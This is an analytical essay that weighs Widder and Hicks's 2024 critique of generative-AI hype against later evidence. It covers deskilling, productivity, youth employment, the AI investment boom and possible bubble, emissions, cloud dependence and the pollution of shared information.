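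The term "hidden labor" is useful for reminding buyers that AI isn't as automatic as it looks, but less useful for deciding what to do, because the workers it covers need different things. A license fee for training data might help an illustrator, but it wouldn't help a content moderator with a bad contract or a programmer whose department is too small.

### Deskilling and brittle infrastructure

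In the introduction to Hicks's 2025 interview with Fast Company, the interviewer writes that deskilling "funnels knowledgeable workers out of their positions" and leaves "brittle infrastructure." A brittle system works under ordinary conditions but fails when something unusual happens, because the people who knew how to handle it are gone. The interviewer applies this idea to AI, and Hicks's *Programmed Inequality* provides the historical example.

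Deskilling can mean that a job needs less skill, or only that managers treat it as if it did. The British operators' work stayed difficult, but they were graded and paid as if it were easy, and the government found out how difficult it was when it tried to staff the jobs with other people. AI could reduce the skill that some work actually needs, since someone with little training may now produce an acceptable contract or computer program. If so, employers aren't repeating the British government's mistake with those tasks, although they may be repeating it with the rest of the job.

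There is already some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* describes a 2025 study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they had to work without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions was 22.4 percent, down about a fifth from 28.4 percent. This is almost exactly what "brittle" means, though a hospital where the AI rarely fails could still detect more lesions overall.

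Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told the magazine that AI often helps senior engineers work faster and better but can hurt younger workers, who learn by working alongside experts. A company could do very well this way for several years and notice the problem only when its senior engineers retired. By then, the people who should have replaced them would have learned less or gone elsewhere.

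### Whether AI makes workers less productive

In 2024, Widder and Hicks wrote that language models often fail to automate the work CEOs said they would, and "instead often decrease employee productivity". Their footnote cites only a Forbes article about a survey in which 77 percent of employees reported that AI had increased workloads and hampered productivity.

This is weak evidence for the word "often". Employees know a lot about their own workloads, but a survey of their feelings doesn't measure their output. Workload and productivity can also rise together. If a manager hears that AI doubles output and then doubles everyone's targets, the staff may be exhausted and still get more done than before. That would be a good reason to worry about managers' power, but it wouldn't show that the software doesn't work.

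The claim is also outdated, because AI can now do some professional work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. It still fell short on more than half of the projects, and a freelance project with clear instructions is easier to hand over than a whole job.

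Software has changed the most. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. This doesn't establish a 45-fold gain in productivity, since more code isn't the same as more useful software, but it is still very hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly slows people down.

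However, engineers are still involved, and they increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. Hicks would probably ask who gets credit for the reviewing, and whether managers will keep paying for it once it looks easy.

### The threat of replacement

Widder and Hicks predicted that some workers would face stagnant or lower wages "owing to the threat, however empty" that employers might replace them with "poor facsimiles of themselves". This is one of the essay's cleverer points, because it explains how AI could hurt workers without being any good. A manager can keep wages down if employees are too afraid of being replaced by a chatbot to ask for a raise, even if the chatbot couldn't do their jobs.

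But workers may defy an empty threat to replace them with AI, and a manager who believes the hype and carries out the threat will soon have work that nobody can do. The remaining workers would then have a strong argument for better pay, though that wouldn't be much comfort to those who had already lost their jobs.

More capable AI makes the threat to replace workers more credible, which counts against what Widder and Hicks said about the technology, but it may also make their conclusion about wages more likely. Suppose an illustrator asks a magazine for $600. If the only alternative is an AI picture of someone with seven fingers on each hand, the editor will probably pay. If the AI picture is good enough and costs almost nothing, the editor can offer $200 and use the AI picture if the illustrator refuses. Better AI therefore weakens the illustrator's bargaining position even if the magazine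 never uses it.

The employment studies of 2026 give this some support, but they disagree about the size of the effect. Jacobin cites Stanford research on payroll data, which found that the fields most exposed to AI lost 16 percent of their workers aged 22 to 25 in little more than a year. In a later paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment for that age group in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

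Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. This is a good reason to treat the French and American results with caution too, though the Stanford gap is large.

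These studies suggest that mass replacement by late 2026 is unlikely, but that trouble for young workers in exposed jobs is fairly likely. They don't directly test Widder and Hicks's prediction, because counts of jobs and hires don't capture workers who keep their jobs but are too frightened to ask for more money. Some workers may even gain bargaining power. A senior engineer who can supervise AI well is worth more to an employer than before, at least until many other people learn to do the same.

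The lesson Hicks draws from the British case may also not hold for better AI. Hicks told the UVA School of Data Science that too much faith in technology ends badly for nearly everyone, except perhaps a few people at the top who get rich quickly by selling it. The British government suffered along with the women it pushed aside because it still needed what they knew. An employer whose AI does the work well may not need its former workers' knowledge, so it could gain while they lose. Those workers would then have no reason to expect managers to realize they had made a mistake and ask them back.

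## The 2024 claim that the AI bubble was deflating, and the harms said to outlast it

Widder and Hicks made their prediction about wages in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*. They claimed that the hype bubble around generative AI was slowly deflating by August 2024, and that its harms would last whatever happened to the bubble. Burned carbon would stay in the atmosphere, workers would still face pressure from AI, and the information commons (the shared stock of text, images and knowledge that people can find, use and trust) would stay polluted.

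The claim about lasting harms doesn't depend on the claim that the bubble was deflating. If the bubble kept growing, most of these harms would probably be larger, since companies would build more data centers and people would publish more machine-written text.

A "hype bubble" could deflate because people stop believing the promises, investors pay less for AI companies, or companies build less. Widder and Hicks care most about belief, but much of their evidence comes from finance, and they describe promoters starting to "lose their top spots on the NASDAQ". So it's fair to check their claim against share prices and spending.

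### The case in August 2024

Their best-known evidence came from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who published "AI's $600B Question" in June 2024, about the gap between what the industry was spending and what it was earning. Nine months earlier, he had called it a $200 billion question. Goldman Sachs also published a skeptical report in June 2024, in which its head of equity research said that AI would have to solve complex problems to justify its cost, "which it isn't designed to do." Widder and Hicks also quote the report's warning that "bubbles take a long time to burst", which is a reason not to expect a quick fall.

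Widder and Hicks gave several other reasons for thinking the bubble was deflating. Higher interest rates had ended "easy money", and AI companies faced lawsuits over their training data. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had said that existing laws contained no exemption for AI. Artists had turned against Adobe over vague wording about training AI on customers' work, and another company was advertising a product as "100% LLM-Free", meaning it used no large language models. These models also kept producing confident falsehoods, and Widder and Hicks saw no clear fix.

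Many people shared Widder and Hicks's view that summer, and it was reasonable at the time. Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2024) wrote *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* a day after the S&P 500's biggest selloff in two years, and described a growing sense that the bubble had begun to deflate. The research firm Gartner said generative AI was heading for a "Trough of Disillusionment".

### What happened instead

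The deflation did not happen in 2024, 2025, or most of 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s quarterly revenue reportedly hits $10bn as its losses grow* (2026). Anthropic took in about $17 billion, though it counts sales through its cloud partners more generously than OpenAI does.

Spending on AI grew as well. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, but growth at this rate contradicts the claim that the bubble was deflating. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion for the whole buildout from 2025 to 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railroad, highway or telecommunications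 booms.

The effect on the rest of the economy has been much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the extra spending on data centers. He found that the spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The gain was small mostly because the country imports about three-quarters of what it buys for the data centers. The gain is about 0.6 percent if we include the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend.

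Furman's estimate excludes any productivity gains, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". So the boom is real, but these figures don't show that it has been worth the money.

The essay's point about interest rates held up poorly at first but may hold up better later. On 4 December 2026 the US government was paying 5.02 percent to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The buildout had gone ahead anyway, partly because the largest builders could pay for it from their own income.

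According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that was about to change. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that have to borrow will care much more about interest rates.

### Why the bubble could still burst

High revenue doesn't protect a company's share price, because investors are paying for revenue they expect later. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is 25 times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. If investors decided that 10 times was enough, OpenAI's value would fall 60 percent to $500 billion, even if it kept all its customers.

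They had some reason to reconsider. Emily Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown in two months and was about 20 percent below the company's target. But two months is a short time, and annualized revenue is an informal measure that projects recent sales over a full year.

The losses are more worrying. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. OpenAI still expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Forlini reports that it has $130 billion, which would last just under three years at that rate. Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million on much larger revenue, so OpenAI's trouble doesn't prove that nobody can make money from AI.

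Cahn's question still has no good answer either. OpenAI's annualized revenue and four times Anthropic's quarterly revenue add up to about $118 billion. Furman puts US spending on data centers and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, about seven times as much. The comparison is rough, since some of that equipment isn't used for AI, other companies sell AI too, and a chip can earn money for several years. But the gap is large, and Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that builders increasingly fill it with forms of debt that hide the real risk.

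AI shares did fall sharply in November 2026. Axios' *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak. In *The AI Bubble* (2026), the economist Dean Baker wrote that the bubble was now deflating fast and that it would have been better if it had burst a year earlier.

Part of Nvidia's fall followed a scandal over its chips reaching China, during which its CEO was out of the job for a few days. AI shares recovered somewhat at the start of December, then dropped again on the news about OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic, which went public in November, was still trading 45 percent above its initial price.

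This may be the start of the deflation that Widder and Hicks described. If so, they were right that there was a bubble, but they were more than two years early in saying it was deflating. They shouldn't get much credit for being right about the bubble, because a prediction that prices will fall at some point is almost bound to come true.

### False outputs and checked proofs

The Goldman Sachs remark that AI isn't designed to solve complex problems has held up worst of everything the essay quotes. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

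In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). Computers checked both proofs.

Widder and Hicks argue that language models make things up because they are "inherently probabilistic machines", and that this has no clear fix. Models do choose their words by probability, but a second program can check the result. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so if a model writes a hundred bad proofs and one good one, the checker will keep only the good one.

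Errors still get through without that kind of check. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

A proof checker can't verify the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that a nonprofit tested seven chatbots on voting logistics before the 2026 midterms, and that 14 percent of October's answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

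Widder and Hicks were wrong to say that nothing can be done about false outputs, but a voter who needs the right polling hours still faces roughly the problem they described.

### Carbon from hype and carbon from demand

The essay's evidence of environmental harm comes from 2024. Plans to retire American coal plants had slowed by 40 percent, while politicians and lobbyists talked about the need to win an "AI war". Microsoft had promised that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emitted, but its 2023 emissions were 30 percent higher than in 2020. Google had stopped claiming to be carbon neutral and had pushed back its net-zero date. Hicks told the UVA School of Data Science that after years of trying to be greener, the industry was suddenly "going in the wrong direction".

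These figures don't show how much coal plants, Microsoft or Google were emitting by late 2026. AI almost certainly uses far more electricity than it did in 2024, given the growth in chip sales. In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated AI's worldwide power demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's, although one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds.

It's harder to say how much of the 2024 damage came from AI. Microsoft's 30 percent increase is measured from 2020, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so other things probably caused some of it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did blame AI, saying that the company's "moonshot" was now five times as far away. But a company missing its climate goal has an obvious reason to prefer an exciting explanation. Widder and Hicks partly make this point when they write that talk about AI gave companies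 a justification for breaking promises already in trouble.

Hype and real demand can produce the same emissions. Suppose a utility keeps a coal plant open for data centers that nobody builds. Hype alone causes that harm, and better forecasts would have prevented it without depriving anyone of anything useful. If the data centers open and millions of people use them, the plant burns the same coal, but debunking the hype won't close it. The public then needs cleaner power or a price on carbon, or has to give up something it wants.

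*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the investment in data centers to both current and expected demand. It finds that consumers and companies are adopting AI rapidly, but that most companies use it lightly or not at all. This suggests that much of the present use is real, but that some of the construction is a bet on future customers.

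Widder and Hicks compare AI's harms to those of radium products and leaded gasoline. Leaded gasoline is now the better comparison, because people kept using gasoline after regulators removed the lead.

### Cloud companies and the information commons

Widder and Hicks also expected the hype to push more institutions into renting computers from a few very large cloud companies. This reliance is another example of path dependence, and it could easily outlast a crash. A hospital that moved its records to a cloud company to use AI would have to pay to move them back, even if the AI disappointed.

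Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier to leave an AI company. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them was then only about three months behind the best closed models. They do less to reduce dependence on cloud companies, because a college that downloads a large model will probably have to rent the chips to run it. One of the newest open-weight models, Ergo, comes from Amazon, which also rents out the chips.

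The essay raises two concerns about the information commons. The first is enclosure, in which companies took enormous amounts of other people's text and art, often in ways that appear to violate copyright, and turned it into private products. The second is pollution with falsehoods. In 2024, Google's AI search answers included advice to put glue in pizza and eat at least one small rock a day. Google can correct its own search answers, but nobody can retract a more plausible falsehood once people have copied it across the web.

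AI has since reached sources that people trust more than a search page. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17 percent of biology preprints, papers that scientists post before formal review, acknowledge the use of language models. This use isn't pollution in itself, since a biologist who uses a chatbot to fix grammar does no harm, and a correct proof adds to shared knowledge whoever wrote it. Counting machine-written text therefore doesn't measure the damage. Researchers would need to know how often people come away believing something false.

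### "Always meant to fail"

Near the end of the essay, Widder and Hicks ask, "what if the hype was always meant to fail?" They suggest the point may have been to make a profit and get institutions dependent on AI before critics or reality caught up. They admit there may never be a satisfactory answer. Their footnote cites a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, about pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a stock, sell it once the price rises and leave the buyers with the loss.

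To prove a pump-and-dump, investigators look at what the promoters knew, what they told buyers and when they sold. A similar charge against a large AI company would need the same kinds of evidence. Internal forecasts that a product would fail, written while executives were promising success, would be very strong evidence, as would testimony from people who were in the meetings. Executives selling their shares shortly before bad news would be suggestive, though people also sell shares for unrelated personal reasons.

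Profiting from a failed product doesn't show that someone planned the failure, because people often earn such profits honestly. A builder gets paid for a hotel that later goes bankrupt. Nvidia gets paid for its chips whether or not the buyer makes money with them, and would presumably prefer customers who succeed and buy more. OpenAI, which lost $10.9 billion in a quarter, fits the theory badly because it has not made its profit and left. Some of its early shareholders may have done very well, but that doesn't show that they planned for the company to fail.

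Britt Paris, who studies information infrastructure, offers a much more plausible version in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* (2026). Paris thinks AI's promises work partly as bluffs that keep share prices rising "until, suddenly, they don't." People who bluff still hope to win, and executives may likewise exaggerate what a product can do because they expect the engineers to catch up. This can mislead buyers just as badly as a planned failure would.

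### The dispute over AI skepticism

The best case against AI skepticism is that it leaves people unprepared for AI that works. The journalist Casey Newton argued in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024) that those who dismiss AI as fake overlook its real dangers. This objection has become much stronger since, because anyone who decided in 2024 that chatbots were a passing fad would have been badly surprised by 2026.

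Even a very good economist can see through the hype about a technology and still underestimate its effects. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that an information technology boom was already raising American productivity when Krugman wrote this.

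Neither Newton nor Smith was arguing against Hicks, and Smith's argument leaves open whether there is an AI bubble. Krugman was wrong about the internet in 1998, but someone who called internet shares a bubble that year would have been right, since they crashed in 2000.

Skeptics can answer that they worry about who bears the losses. Paris argues that when bubbles burst, the powerful backers escape and the losses fall on ordinary people, including those who don't know their pensions are invested in AI. Baker makes a similar point about retirement accounts and insurance companies. The Federal Reserve economists also give skeptics some support, since they find only small effects on productivity so far.

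But Paris also calls AI "a product that barely works", which was already doubtful in March 2026 and is very hard to defend now. The argument about pensions doesn't depend on that claim. The better AI works, the more of their savings people will put into it, and they can still lose a great deal if they pay too much.
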